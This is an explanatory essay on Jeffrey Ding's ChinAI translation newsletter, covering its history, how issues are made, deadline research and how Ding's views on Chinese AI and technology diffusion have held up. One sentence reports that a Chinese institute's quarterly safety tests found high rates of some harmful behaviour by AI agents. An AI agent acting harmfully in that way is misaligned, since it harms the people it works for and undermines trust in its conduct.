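# Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter as a way to learn and to build a field

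## What is ChinAI, and how did it begin?

ChinAI is an email newsletter in which the political scientist Jeffrey Ding translates Chinese writing on artificial intelligence into English and comments on it. Ding started it in early 2018 while he was a student at Oxford and has sent it out most weeks since. He picks company profiles from the technology press, white papers from government institutes, essays by professors, and blog posts, all written by Chinese authors for Chinese readers. Much of it is public online, but few people outside China read it.

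Ding moved from Shanghai to Iowa City when he was three. He kept up his Chinese at a weekend school in an apartment basement, he recalled in early 2021 in McKinsey Global Institute's *Forward Thinking on China and artificial intelligence with Jeffrey Ding*. He majored in Chinese at the University of Iowa, then went to Oxford as a Rhodes Scholar. He is now an assistant professor of political science at George Washington University.

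### From an internship to a newsletter

Ding came to the subject through AI governance, the study and practice of how governments, companies and other institutions steer the development and use of AI. While he was at Oxford, a research group called the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) was starting up there, then part of the university's Future of Humanity Institute. Ding applied for a GovAI internship that listed "Chinese language expertise preferred" among its qualifications.

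Ding was not an obvious recruit, since his master's work was on Chinese foreign policy in Africa and he had no technical training. He told Wiblin and Harris (2020), in *Jeff Ding on China, its AI dream, and what we get wrong*, that he became interested in AI through a student group at Oxford that teamed machine learning doctoral students with people like him. He described his path as a series of lucky opportunities.

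In a London talk in October 2019, which Wiblin and Harris published alongside their interview, Ding explained why a governance group would want someone who could read Chinese. By most accounts China was the world's second power, and its internet giants did a good deal of the research, so any serious discussion of how to manage the technology had to include it. He argued that China also matters to people who think less of its capabilities, because politicians and executives elsewhere use it as a bogeyman to justify what they want to do at home. His example was Mark Zuckerberg, whose leaked notes cited competition with China as a reason not to break up Facebook. If he is right, a mistaken picture of Chinese AI can distort American policy regardless of how good Chinese AI is.

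GovAI took Ding on, and he began the report that became *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018). During the research he kept finding Chinese texts that few Western analysts had digested. One was a book of about 500 pages on China's AI strategy. Tencent, one of China's largest technology firms and the company behind the messaging app WeChat, wrote it with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The book even explained each of the Asilomar AI Principles, guidelines for safe and beneficial AI that came out of a 2017 conference in California. It led Ding to other Chinese writing about very advanced AI.

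Ding started translating chapters and sections and emailing them to colleagues, "ten or so friends" by his count. They responded well, so he carried on with a weekly email, which he eventually expanded into a newsletter. He had to read this material for the report anyway, and translating it made the reading useful to other people. The format also suited him because he had kept a blog since his first year as an undergraduate, and he saw the newsletter as a new version of a blog, with the advantage that it went straight to interested readers.

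The first issue of Jeffrey Ding's *ChinAI Newsletter* probably went out in March 2018, the month the Future of Humanity Institute published his report. The newsletter's archive dates issue 10 to May 2018, and nine weeks earlier would be between the end of February and the end of March. Ding also said in the McKinsey interview that the third anniversary was coming up, which fits that date.

Accounts differ on whether Ding was a master's or a doctoral student when he started ChinAI, but a master's student is more likely. He says the call for interns came during his master's, and the newsletter followed soon after. In the early issues he calls himself only "a grad student". He was working on his doctorate (DPhil) at Oxford by June 2019, according to his biography from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress and before which he testified that month.

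### The language asymmetry

Ding bases his case for the newsletter on what he calls a language asymmetry, in which Chinese readers follow English-language writing on AI far more closely than English readers follow Chinese writing. In a 2019 article for the technology news site TechNode, adapted from an issue of ChinAI, he wrote that Chinese outlets published translations "within a day or two", along with analysis, of items such as a report on malicious uses of AI, any breakthrough by DeepMind or OpenAI, and an op-ed on human-centred AI by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. He attributed the speed to competition in China's fast-growing science and technology press, which includes Xinzhiyuan, Leiphone and Jiqizhixin.

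Chinese researchers don't depend on translation alone. Most can read English, as Ding pointed out in *MIT Technology Review* and The China Project's *Hype and reality in Chinese artificial intelligence* repeated. A Chinese engineer curious about a new DeepMind result could therefore read the original or wait a day for the translation, but an American curious about how Tencent organised its engineers usually couldn't read the original or find a translation.

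Ding's interviewer at McKinsey, Michael Chui, had seen the same thing from the other side. When his institute published something in English, it appeared on the Chinese social network Weibo well before the institute had finished its official translation. Neither man had counted translations in the two directions, so the evidence is anecdotal, but both worked across the two languages and had noticed this independently.

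To explain what English readers were missing, Ding asked Wiblin and Harris to imagine a German who wants to learn about Silicon Valley. That German would not rely on the German news magazine *Der Spiegel*, which may have only three people on the subject, when the American press has *MIT Technology Review*, Bloomberg, *The New York Times* and many more. English speakers who learn about Chinese AI only from foreign correspondents are in roughly the position of a German who reads only *Der Spiegel*. Ding thought that the correspondents did great work, but that there were too few of them to cover more than a small fraction of what Chinese writers published every day.

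The comparison is imperfect because Chinese reporters can't write about Chinese companies as freely as American reporters can write about Silicon Valley. Ding acknowledged this, saying that foreign correspondents get stories that are unavailable in China's censored media. He gave the example of facial recognition aimed at ethnic minorities, a use of the technology whose ethics Chinese writers could not openly discuss. Someone who read only Chinese sources would have a badly incomplete view of that subject.

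The Chinese press was surprisingly informative even about Xinjiang, the region where China's Uyghur minority is concentrated. Issue 11, Ding's *Companies involved in expanding China's public security apparatus in Xinjiang* (2018), used Chinese articles about firms selling to the security services there. Megvii, a facial recognition company then worth $1 billion, had attracted attention at a security expo in the regional capital and had become an official technical support unit for a police video laboratory. Bitmain, a chip company, hoped to contribute to the region's "long-term peace and stability", an official phrase that appeared in both articles. Censorship kept criticism out of the coverage, but the articles still reported what the companies were happy to say about themselves. For criticism, Ding linked to the Uyghur Human Rights Project, which argued that Xinjiang had become a testing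 ground for the Chinese security state.

In the description of the *ChinAI Newsletter*'s audio edition, Ding acknowledges that journalists and China specialists offer important insights, but bets that on many questions "the people with the most knowledge and insight are Chinese people themselves". In 2021 he told McKinsey Global Institute that much less information flowed from Chinese into English than from English into Chinese. "Once that asymmetry is gone, there's no use for me," he said. He thought the gap was closing a little because newer outlets and research centres had begun to draw on Chinese sources.

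### What readers get, and who pays

The early issues were simple. Issue 11 opened with a line on who Ding was, introduced its translations with a few bullet points, linked to other people's work and ended by thanking readers who had commented on the translations. Ding wrote that he hoped to build a community of people interested in the subject. When a text seemed especially important, he gave it the whole issue. Issue 14, *The Bostrom of China*, covered a long essay on the risks of superintelligence by Zhao Tingyang, one of China's best-known living philosophers.

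Much of ChinAI's material comes from sources that official translation projects tend to overlook. Ding told Costigan (2020), in *Four Specialists Describe Their Diverse Approaches to China's AI Development*, that about half of what he translated came from new science and technology outlets that publish mostly on WeChat. About ten of these outlets had AI as a main focus. DigiChina, a translation project he also contributed to, was working on the same gap in translation, but Ding thought the gap included informal analysis as well as official documents.

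The format has since become more settled. In a typical issue, Ding now summarises one Chinese article, called the feature translation, and usually links to his full English version. Recommended reading follows. The feature in the issue of 4 May 2026 was an essay by a university lecturer who felt that classroom cameras had turned teaching into a performance. The recommended reading included a *Foreign Affairs* article and a safety evaluation of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese AI model.

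Every couple of months Ding sends a different kind of issue, "Around the Horn", named after an American sports programme. It previews ten Chinese articles that caught his eye. One preview in *Around the Horn (26th episode)*, from mid-2026, covers an article on automated traffic overtaking human traffic on the web. Ding summarises the argument in two sentences, then identifies the outlet as a technology media platform in Tianjin whose work he had translated before. This helps readers who don't know the publication and can't judge it themselves. One of the ten articles wins fuller coverage. The issue of 12 October 2026, for example, covered the previous week's winner, an essay on American dominance in data centres. According to *Around the Horn (21st episode)*, these issues reflect the purpose of the whole newsletter, which is to get people to read what smart Chinese people are reading and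 writing.

Everyone receives the same issues of ChinAI whether or not they pay, and readers who can afford a subscription cover the cost for the rest. Ding compares this to how readers support *The Guardian* or Wikipedia. Part of the money goes to people who contribute translations and analysis.

ChinAI had paying subscribers by November 2019, when its *Dispatch from the Beijing Academy of AI Conference (BAAI) 2019* (2019), issue 73, thanked more than 100 of them. In the 2021 interview Ding dated the introduction of payment slightly too late, to "last year", which would mean 2020. At that stage paying subscribers got one small extra, a library document that sorted all the translations by category. ChinAI had passed 4,000 subscribers by June 2019, so perhaps one reader in forty was paying.

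Ding estimated that he had about 8,500 readers in early 2021. USCC's *Jeffrey Ding Bio* (2023) gives a figure of more than 12,000 subscribers for February 2023, and an undated profile at ChinaFile, an online magazine about China, gives more than 14,000. Growth was steady and, if anything, slowed, from roughly 270 new subscribers a month up to June 2019 to about 150 a month between early 2021 and early 2023. These figures count people on the mailing list, some of whom will not open every email.

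The issue numbers are more certain. Ding had published 48 issues by 10 April 2019, according to The China Project, and Pod Engine's podcast listing, *ChinAI Newsletter*, dates issue 377 to 12 October 2026. That is about five issues every six weeks over eight and a half years, and the pace in the first year was almost the same as the average since. Ding calls the schedule "(sometimes) weekly".

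## How does a weekly translation keep a researcher reading?

About once a week, Ding has to find a Chinese article worth explaining, read it closely enough to translate it, and tell ChinAI's thousands of subscribers why it matters. The newsletter can be seen as a commitment device, an arrangement a person makes now so that failing to do something later is harder or has worse consequences. This is an interpretation. When Ding explains why he kept going, he talks about the good reaction to his early emails.

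### How Ding makes an issue

Ding begins by scanning Chinese sources that he has collected over the years. The ten articles he previewed in one mid-2026 issue came from ten different outlets, including the China Software Developer Network, the country's largest community of software developers, and Huxiu, a platform that mixes its own articles with readers' contributions. He had followed one of the ten, an account called Shuzi Lichang, since 2021 without reading it closely. He told Wiblin and Harris that, by his estimate, about 60% of what he read on Chinese AI was in Chinese and the rest in English.

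He then picks a piece, usually one he "really enjoyed reading that week", as he told McKinsey Global Institute. Sometimes a contributor pitches one instead.

When Wiblin asked if he was fluent, Ding answered that he could "plug things into Google translate and then correct them afterwards". He corrects the text line by line and uses Pleco, a Chinese dictionary app, to look up idioms, which cause particular trouble. Google Translate saves him typing, but he can't correct a line without reading the original. He therefore has to read the dull and hard paragraphs that he could skim or guess at if he were only commenting on the article.

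Next, Ding writes a short note on the context and a list of takeaways. For these he sometimes goes beyond the article to check a claim that a translation alone would simply repeat. In issue 73, on the Beijing Academy of AI conference, ChinAI reported a speech in which the dean of the academy's research institute said that it had released the world's largest object detection dataset, a collection of labelled images for training software to find things in pictures. Ding checked the paper that introduced the dataset and found that it came from Megvii, the facial recognition company, and acknowledged the academy as one of three funders. His "cynical take" was that the academy's contribution was mostly public relations.

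The issue ends with recommended reading, much of it in English, so he has to keep up with other people's research as well.

### Issue 61 from start to finish

Other people do much of the work on some issues of the newsletter. Issue 61, Ding's *A Backlash to Social Credit Blacklists?*, went out in August 2019 and covered China's social credit system, a loose set of schemes for scoring and blacklisting people and companies.

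Ding found an opinion piece from the *Qianjiang Evening News* through the American Mandarin Society's newsletter. It was about a teacher in Shandong province who was put on a social credit blacklist for beating pupils with textbooks, and the writer used the case to argue against an all-encompassing credit system. Ding translated the piece with Ryan Soh, a first-time contributor and stock market analyst who had studied Chinese in Beijing.

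Two specialists then looked at the translation. Jeremy Daum, a fellow at Yale Law School's China Center, led Ding and Soh to a second article, from the news site The Paper, with more detail on how the blacklist worked in practice, and they translated that too. Shazeda Ahmed, a doctoral candidate at Berkeley, helped with specialized terms and did what Ding called a full "sanity check" on his analysis. At the time, Ding was trying to find someone to act as editor for every issue.

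Ding drew three takeaways from the articles:

- Many readers would be surprised to see such open criticism in the Chinese press. He thought this was partly because they viewed China through a "techno-orientalist" lens, projecting their own hopes and fears about technology onto Chinese people.
- "Credit system" can refer to several things, among them the national and provincial social credit schemes, the central bank's credit records and the courts' blacklists, so confusion is understandable even within China.
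- The articles hardly mentioned technology. Ahmed had seen official documents that spoke vaguely of adding AI and big data, but the applications she had found were "limited and fragmented".

The recommended links also included some back-and-forth. Ding shared a study by Joy Dantong Ma of the think tank MacroPolo on where Chinese researchers at a leading machine learning conference ended up working, and wrote that he wanted to know more about its method. He published Ma's reply that she had used a sample because the conference had more than 15,000 authors over the decade.

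Ding kept adding to the issue after he had sent it. Under "Notes Added Later" he summarised a survey of 2,209 people in China by the political scientist Genia Kostka, in which 80% approved of social credit systems and only 1% disapproved. This complicates his first takeaway, because a newspaper can attack one blacklisting while most people approve of the system. A reader who read only the original email could easily have overestimated the backlash.

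Ding drew on the work that October, when Wiblin asked him which misunderstandings about Chinese AI remained. He brought up social credit, cited Daum, and described a low-tech system of blacklists and credit scores.

### Letting readers choose

In "Around the Horn" issues, Ding previews ten articles and lets readers help choose which to translate. They vote by replying to the email or leaving a comment, and paying subscribers' votes count a little more. In a comment on the mid-2026 issue, one reader listed four favourites and said they were biased towards the third because it was about a former teacher of theirs.

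Once readers have voted, Ding is committed to the winning article and can't easily swap it for a shorter one. The risk to him is small, though. He promises "no skips", meaning that any of the ten articles would have made a good feature, so readers can only choose among articles he already wants to read.

The format also broadens his reading. An Around the Horn issue has no feature translation, so he can read ten articles in less depth that week and one in full the next. Some of the articles are far from his subject. The list in the 21st Around the Horn issue, in 2025, for example, ended with a long report on a factory that made 100-kilogram blocks of ice during a heatwave.

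### Looking back once a year

Reading fifty separate articles can leave a person with unconnected impressions. Around each anniversary of the newsletter, Ding looks back over the year, and in some years he has made himself work out what the articles had in common.

Ding's first review, *What I learned from a year of translating Chinese articles about AI* (2019), was the most thorough of the early ones. He drew five lessons from the year and supported them with pieces he had translated. For instance, to argue that Western observers overestimate Chinese AI, he paired an investor's essay about Tencent with a Huxiu article about China's four technology giants. The problems described in the Tencent essay might have been exceptional to one company, but the Huxiu article made it more plausible that the weakness was general.

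Some anniversaries have involved less work. The fourth anniversary issue, in 2022, ran an ordinary feature on programmers who reach 35, followed by a list of Ding's four favourite issues with a line or so on each. The list helps new readers find good articles but doesn't require him to compare them. Ding (2026) returned to the fuller form in April 2026 with eight things he had learned over the past year. Two weeks earlier, he had published an update to issue 10, from May 2018, on a company described as China's Palantir. Revisiting an old translation lets him check what he believed then against what happened.

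### What holds him to it

*Commitment Devices* (Bryan, Karlan and Nelson, 2009) separates soft commitments, which have only psychological consequences, from hard commitments, which have actual ones. ChinAI is mostly a soft commitment. If Ding skips a week, nobody fines him, but people who expected an email don't get one. He cares what they think, and when the list passed 10,000 subscribers in 2022, he wrote that "we all want our work to be recognized".

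Paying supporters gave Ding a small financial reason to keep going, since they could cancel. But there were only about 180 of them at that point, fewer than 2% of the list, and much of their money went to contributors, so the income probably wasn't what kept him going.

Ding learns from the newsletter because he can't finish a translation without reading the text closely. A schedule and an audience make sure that something goes out each week, but a writer could fill a newsletter with opinions about headlines without learning anything.

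### Do deadlines work?

For two decades the best-known evidence that deadlines help was a 2002 paper by Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch. Sixty people had three weeks to proofread three texts, each with 100 errors. Those with weekly deadlines reportedly made 136.1 corrections on average, compared with 71.1 for those with a single deadline at the end.

Those results were false. In *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)*, Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2026) found that 18 of the 20 people in the single-deadline group had a "twin" with the same score on all three texts. They concluded that someone had severely tampered with the data or made them up. The journal retracted the paper on 2 September 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted* (2026). In *An Update*, Ariely (2026) acknowledged "serious anomalies" and wrote that he could not explain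 them from his records or memory.

The replication that prompted the investigation is a better guide. For *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance”*, Hyndman and Bisin (2025) recruited 124 people at an American university and gave each three texts of computer-generated academic nonsense. Participants earned 20 cents for every error they found and lost $2 for every day they were late. Hyndman and Bisin randomly assigned some participants evenly spaced deadlines, let others set their own, and gave the rest only the final date, three weeks away.

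About 90% of the participants who could set their own deadlines did so, even though an early deadline could only cost them money. But the type of deadline made no detectable difference to errors found, days late or pay. For errors found, the F-statistic, which compares the variation between groups with the variation within them, was 0.18, well below the roughly 3.07 needed for statistical significance. Many people gave up, and even the group that submitted the most work, which had evenly spaced deadlines, handed in only 52% of the texts.

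Earlier experiments had similar results. *Present-bias, procrastination and deadlines in a field experiment* (Bisin and Hyndman, 2019) found that students wanted to set themselves deadlines, but that deadlines didn't raise completion rates. Burger, Charness and Lynham (2010) used a longer task, paying people $95 if they logged 75 hours of study over five weeks. More than 60% finished when they could spread the hours as they liked, but only about 40% did when they also had to meet weekly quotas.

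Wertenbroch accepts that the 2002 results are false but points out that there is still good evidence that people want commitments. That doesn't show the commitments help, and on this evidence a weekly deadline alone probably does little to keep Ding reading.

Ding's situation differs from the experiments in ways that could matter. The participants worked alone for small sums, on texts that Hyndman and Bisin found frustrating, and nobody was waiting to read the results. None of these studies tested the effect of an audience. Ding also chooses what he works on. Among the people who finished all three texts in the replication, those who enjoyed the task more tended to spend longer on it. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that picking articles he likes may matter more than the schedule.

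We can't know how much Ding would have read without ChinAI, but he has studied Chinese technology for his whole career and would surely have read a lot of Chinese anyway. The newsletter more likely changed how closely he read and how often he read things he didn't need for a paper.

### What it costs

In the early days Ding translated as many as 10,000 words a week. If he corrected 1,000 words an hour, which is a guess, that would have taken ten hours a week before he wrote any commentary, while he was also studying for a degree.

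In November 2019 Ding told readers that he had struggled with severe neck pain the year before and doubted that it would ever go away completely. He didn't blame the newsletter, but the pain made him realise that he could no longer "churn out" so much and needed to rely on contributors. He described the result as a much more balanced life. But when somebody else corrects the draft, he loses some of the close reading that made the exercise useful to him as a student of the subject. He regains some of that by writing his own analysis, as he did with the dataset in issue 73.

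The routine also takes time from other kinds of reading. Around the Horn draws on articles from the past week or so, and someone who reads that way every week could easily neglect books and older research. Ding seems aware of this danger. He advised would-be China specialists to read the general academic literature in their field as well, and said that only about half of his own work was specifically on Chinese AI, with the rest on technology and great-power competition more broadly. He had also stopped following Hong Kong politics closely because he had to limit what he covered, even though he had worked for the territory's legislature and marched with protesters there in 2014.

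Ding has never been strict about the schedule, and the "(sometimes) weekly" in his footer goes back at least to issue 61. He is relaxed about productivity in general. In 2019 he spent a week posting on Twitter about the time he had wasted, so that other people would feel better about wasting theirs. Wiblin asked whether the posts were a "commitment contract" to get more work done, and Ding said no, they were a short-lived fad.

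Ding sent 12 of a possible 13 weekly issues between 9 March and 1 June 2026, although his schedule is loose and, in theory, each skipped week makes the next one easier to skip. The looseness may have helped him keep going. In the study-hours experiment, more people failed to finish under rigid weekly quotas, whereas Ding can miss a week, or send an issue a day late after a holiday weekend, and carry on with the next article.

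## What did Ding learn from it, and how well has that held up?

Ding's 2018 report, *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, came out of the same reading as his early emails. He organised it around four claims about Chinese AI that he considered myths, and he went through them with Wiblin and Harris:

- China's AI strategy began with a State Council plan in July 2017. In fact, companies and local governments were already working on AI, and the central government was partly following them.
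- Beijing directs everything from the top. Ding found that ministries, companies and local governments had their own strategies, which sometimes conflicted.
- China has overtaken the United States. Ding put its capabilities at about half the American level.
- Nobody in China discusses AI safety or ethics. Ding had read and translated people who did.

Chinese sources were especially useful on the 2017 plan. They showed that Chinese strategists thought China was behind, because the Obama White House had published three papers on AI in 2016 and Japan already had plans for its robotics industry. Someone who read only the plan could easily have missed this. Many Western observers thought China had taken the lead by issuing a national strategy, and that their own governments needed to catch up.

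### The index he gave up

The estimate of "about half" came from Ding's AI Potential Index, which combined measures of hardware, data, research and the commercial AI sector. His colleagues at GovAI had debated whether to publish it. In October 2019 he told his London audience that it was not a good approximation.

Ding's measure of data, for example, was flawed because it used the number of mobile phone users as a stand-in for how much data a country had. Having a billion phone users doesn't help a company teach a car to drive. Each kind of data is useful only for particular applications, and companies sometimes don't need much of it. Ding later told McKinsey Global Institute that he believed Waymo, the self-driving car company, had driven more simulated miles than real ones in the previous year.

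In June 2019, Ding made a second attempt at assessing China's AI capabilities, this time at the request of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission. He now divided AI into layers. The bottom layer was the open-source software that developers everywhere build on, such as PyTorch and TensorFlow. He cited a white paper that found American companies had developed 66% of it. The middle layer was the algorithms that companies license to each other, and the top layer was finished products such as smart speakers. He also separated fields within AI, since a Chinese company might well lead in processing Chinese text and be behind in English. A policymaker can learn much more from this approach about where each country is ahead, although it gives no single number to quote.

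In the London talk, which drew mainly on the 70 or so issues of ChinAI he had published by then, Ding argued that people are just as careless with the word "China". He gave the example of Lenovo, a Chinese company that sided with the American firm Qualcomm in a vote on a 5G standard. After the news leaked and caused a big debate in China, Lenovo publicly apologised and denied that it had voted against Huawei.

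### From knives to great powers

One article Ding translated was about making knives. It came from Jiqizhineng, a Chinese outlet covering AI in industry, and described how Shuzhilian, a little-known company in Chengdu, could use cameras and machine learning to find defects on a production line. Leading Chinese manufacturers had defect rates of about 1%, compared with as little as 0.2% or 0.3% for similar products in Germany, South Korea and Switzerland. Ding told McKinsey Global Institute that he started talking about "unsexy AI" while working on this translation. He thought better knives would never make the front page of *The Wall Street Journal* but mattered as much as facial recognition.

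The reason is that Ding considers AI a general-purpose technology, one that can improve almost every part of an economy. In an interview with the Economic Innovation Group (EIG 2024), a Washington think tank, he suggested a way to tell such technologies from others. He said advances in AI will transform electric cars, but advances in electric cars are not transforming AI.

General-purpose technologies take a long time to produce large gains. When electric motors reached factories, owners first replaced the central steam engine with a single motor, which still drove every machine through shafts and belts. Later they used a motor for each group of machines. The large gains came only when each machine had its own motor, which required rearranging the factory and teaching workers new skills.

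If most of the benefit comes this late, inventing something first matters less than spreading it through the economy, which Ding calls diffusion. He makes this argument in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). One of his cases is Japan, which by the late twentieth century dominated new industries such as consumer electronics and seemed likely to overtake the United States. It never did, Ding told The Wire China, because it was much slower to adopt computers across its economy.

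The link between ChinAI and "unsexy AI" is well documented, because Ding described it himself. He also used the newsletter to illustrate his wider argument. In the London talk, he cited a recent issue about a platform that CASIC, a state-owned aerospace company, was building to connect factory machines. He presented the platform as a possible Chinese equivalent of nineteenth-century American manufacturing methods.

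It is likely that Ding found the theory in economic history and that the newsletter gave him Chinese examples few other political scientists had read. He credits economists such as Paul David and Erik Brynjolfsson, and he draws on Thomas Hughes's *Networks of Power* for the history of electricity. The idea that the translations led him to the theory is only an inference.

### The yearly reviews

In his first yearly review, in 2019, Ding listed five lessons. One was the language asymmetry. The others were that Western observers overrate Chinese AI, that public security was a large driver of Chinese AI, that thinking in terms of national technologies leaves out a lot, and that Chinese people care about privacy and AI ethics.

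Ding's earlier lessons were mostly corrections of what outsiders believed. The eight lessons in his April 2026 review, issue 353, were about "China's AI ecosystem" itself, and the review linked to an earlier issue on AI safety governance. By then he was writing for readers who knew much more about Chinese AI. His other 2026 issues are a better test of the earlier lessons.

In 2019 Ding cited a list of China's top 100 AI companies on which public security firms were the largest group. Security now looks like one use of AI among many. Ding still covers surveillance, as in the May 2026 issue on classroom cameras, but none of the ten articles he shortlisted in mid-2026 was about policing. They covered chatbots, chips, companion robots and the job market.

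**National technologies.** In 2019 Ding illustrated how entangled the American and Chinese technology industries were with Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing, which had trained more than 4,800 Chinese interns, over 500 of whom were working at large Chinese technology companies. The industries are still entangled. In 2026 he noted that Perplexity, an American AI company, offered its subscribers the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. But companies on both sides have begun to distance themselves. According to one of the articles on the mid-2026 shortlist, Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, had quietly added code to its programming tool to identify Chinese users. After people discovered the code, Alibaba told its staff to remove all Claude software from their computers.

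Ding's lesson about ethics has held up well. In 2019 he could cite essays by professors and a research centre that had checked the privacy policies of 1,550 websites and apps. By 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology was publishing quarterly safety tests. For the second quarter, it reported high rates of some harmful behaviour by AI agents.

### Do outsiders still overrate Chinese AI?

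Ding's evidence in 2019 was mostly about Tencent and its rivals. The essay by the investor Li Guofei in Ding's first review drew on interviews with people inside Tencent and described customer data as the "private property" of separate departments. WeChat's advertising algorithms belonged to a department that couldn't see the WeChat team's data, and "pitifully few" engineers worked only on algorithms. Ding also told Fortune (2019) that reports of China's lead in AI patents and papers left out how much more often researchers outside China cited American ones than Chinese ones.

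This was good evidence that people overrated Chinese AI in 2018, but studying Tencent's advertising department was a poor guide to what Chinese companies would build next. DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised much of the world in January 2025, did not exist until 2023, and its parent was an investment firm. In 2026 the food delivery company Meituan became the first to train a model with a trillion parameters entirely on Chinese chips.

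On frontier models, the lesson has not held up well. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are now Chinese, and they are some months behind the strongest American systems. *Why China's Affordable AI Is a Worry for Silicon Valley* (Rai, 2026) describes Chinese models as almost on a par with the best, even though their developers had less money and couldn't buy the most advanced chips. This would have surprised someone who relied on the 2019 lesson as a general rule more than someone who ignored it.

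*Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, however, argues that Chinese laboratories mostly follow American breakthroughs. DeepSeek's chief executive has said he decided to hire language model researchers only after ChatGPT became popular. When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, Bloomberg reported that it had failed to narrow the American lead. According to *The Stack*, a newsletter based on Chinese-language news, Chinese coverage gave more attention to how quickly the model ran on eight different Chinese chips.

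People also still exaggerate particular achievements. In mid-2026 Ding corrected reports that DeepSeek and Zhipu had trained their latest models entirely on Chinese chips. His habit of checking technical details has held up better than the lesson he drew from it, partly because checking can also catch underestimates.

Ding's doubts about China's adoption of AI look stronger. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, he blamed the gap on slow uptake of earlier digital technologies, regulatory obstacles and a shortage of skills. In 2026 he wrote that Chinese businesses used cloud computing at half the American rate, even though China has strong cloud companies such as Alibaba. This is indirect evidence, since a company that was slow to adopt the cloud could still adopt AI quickly.

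Some newer evidence points the other way. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao had 100 million daily users over the Chinese New Year holiday in February 2026, according to Fortune (2026). China's leaders have also made adoption a national goal. Kong and Li (2026), in *From "Digital Foundations" to "AI Everywhere"*, describe an "AI+ Initiative" that aims to put AI into every sector and defines AI as a general-purpose technology, as Ding does. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and other agencies have followed it with *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, which covers how industries from aerospace to pharmaceuticals should use large models.

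But chatting with Doubao at home doesn't make a factory more productive, and a plan doesn't guarantee results. Enthusiasm can also fade fast. In *China's Compute Year in Review*, published in early 2026, Ding translated an article from the technology site Leiphone about "all-in-one machines", computers sold with AI models already installed. Chinese companies had hyped them at the start of 2025, but four months later they were "things of the past". Without good figures on how many Chinese firms use AI in their main work, it is too early to say that China has closed the gap.

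### The case against the diffusion argument

If AI spreads as slowly as electricity did, a lead of a few months in frontier models matters very little. Anthropic takes nearly the opposite view. It argued in its May 2026 paper *2028* that the United States and its allies have "only a limited period of time" to stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party, and that AI could soon alter the balance of power between nations.

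The critics' best argument is that AI could spread faster than electricity did. Factory owners had to rebuild their factories to benefit from motors, whereas AI runs on computers and phones that people already have. Wiblin suggested to Ding in 2019 that software can scale up much faster than electrical infrastructure. AI can also do some of the work of installing itself, such as writing the code that connects it to a company's records, which no earlier technology could do. And some uses don't require AI to spread through the economy at all. For example, a government needs only one capable model and a small team to find weaknesses in another country's software.

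Ding replied in issue 360, *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* (2026), that his book had confirmed slow timelines for more than ten general-purpose technologies. Electricity took decades to change armed forces, and did so mainly through communications, transport and logistics rather than new weapons.

Ding accepted that AI might be different if it speeds up its own development, but he responded by citing an experiment at OpenAI in which three engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up "AI slop", and they had to redefine their jobs around setting up and monitoring AI agents. Ding asked readers to imagine making the same changes across a whole economy or army.

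The example supports his argument less than he suggests. The team did adapt, and AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, so at least one industry has reorganised in a few years rather than decades. Software companies are probably the easiest case, though, and hospitals and armies will take longer. One reader of issue 360 admired the book but objected, fairly, that Ding had given self-improving AI a single sentence and otherwise dismissed it. Ding's history is good evidence about technologies that people had to install themselves, but it can't settle what happens when the technology does part of that work.

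Ding was more persuasive about why the timeline matters for policy. Limits on chip exports to China may slow its laboratories now but encourage it to build its own chip industry. If AI transforms national power within two years, that drawback hardly matters. If it takes ten years or more, the controls could backfire before they do much good.

### What the sources leave out

Ding's conclusions depend on what Chinese writers can publish, and he concedes that censorship leaves some stories to foreign correspondents. Censors have little reason to suppress an article about defective knives, but censorship is a more serious problem for his conclusions about privacy. Ding told McKinsey Global Institute that the lively Chinese debate was about abuse of data by companies rather than by the government. That debate shows that Chinese people care about privacy, as he claimed in 2019, but it can't show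 what they think about state surveillance.

Trade journalism has a different problem in that it can read like advertising. In 2022 Ding translated an article from Jiqizhineng, the outlet behind the knife story, on AInnovation, a company that sold AI systems to factories and was about to list its shares in Hong Kong. Wu (2022), in *Analyzing the first AI + manufacturing stock*, took many of the figures from the company's prospectus and called the company's efficiency "excellent". AInnovation had made an adjusted loss of 81 million yuan on revenue of 553 million in the first nine months of 2021. Wu reported the losses but stressed how fast they were shrinking. The promises in the knife article deserve similar caution.

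Some of Ding's sources are more critical. He recommends Caijing ELaw, an account affiliated with a business magazine known for its investigations, and used it for his 2022 feature on older programmers.

Ding also chooses nearly everything in the newsletter himself. He looks for "unsexy" topics, which are the important ones according to his theory, so he could keep finding support for the theory in articles he picked because of it. Reader votes don't solve this, since readers choose from his shortlist. Ding raised a similar worry in ChinAI's fourth anniversary issue, where he wrote that newsletters dominated by one voice, often a man's, can do harm if they get too big.

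### When the translator gives his own opinion

In place of a feature translation, Ding used issue 360 to attack seven assumptions in Anthropic's paper, four in the main text and three in footnotes. He compared the company to a church, drawing on his experience as a former evangelical to describe what he saw as dogma, including a habit of announcing that the end is near. He had already written a rebuttal to an essay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, posted in January 2025.

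Most of his evidence in the issue came from his own research and American sources, so knowing Chinese gave him little advantage in this argument, and his translations are little reason to trust it more than any other opinion piece. He wrote that good research needs a healthy amount of doubt, and he partly met that standard. In the footnotes he granted "some validity" to Anthropic's worry that Chinese laboratories might have to show the government dangerous capabilities first. But he also wrote that his work "thoroughly debunks" the idea that China would win on adoption, which is too strong for evidence that rests partly on cloud computing.

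A few days later, the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily criticised Anthropic on different grounds. In *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), it objected that a technology firm had no business advising Washington on China, and set aside the merits of the company's proposals, which Ding had argued about. If Ding had translated this article instead, his readers would have learned more about official Chinese opinion and less about whether Anthropic was right.

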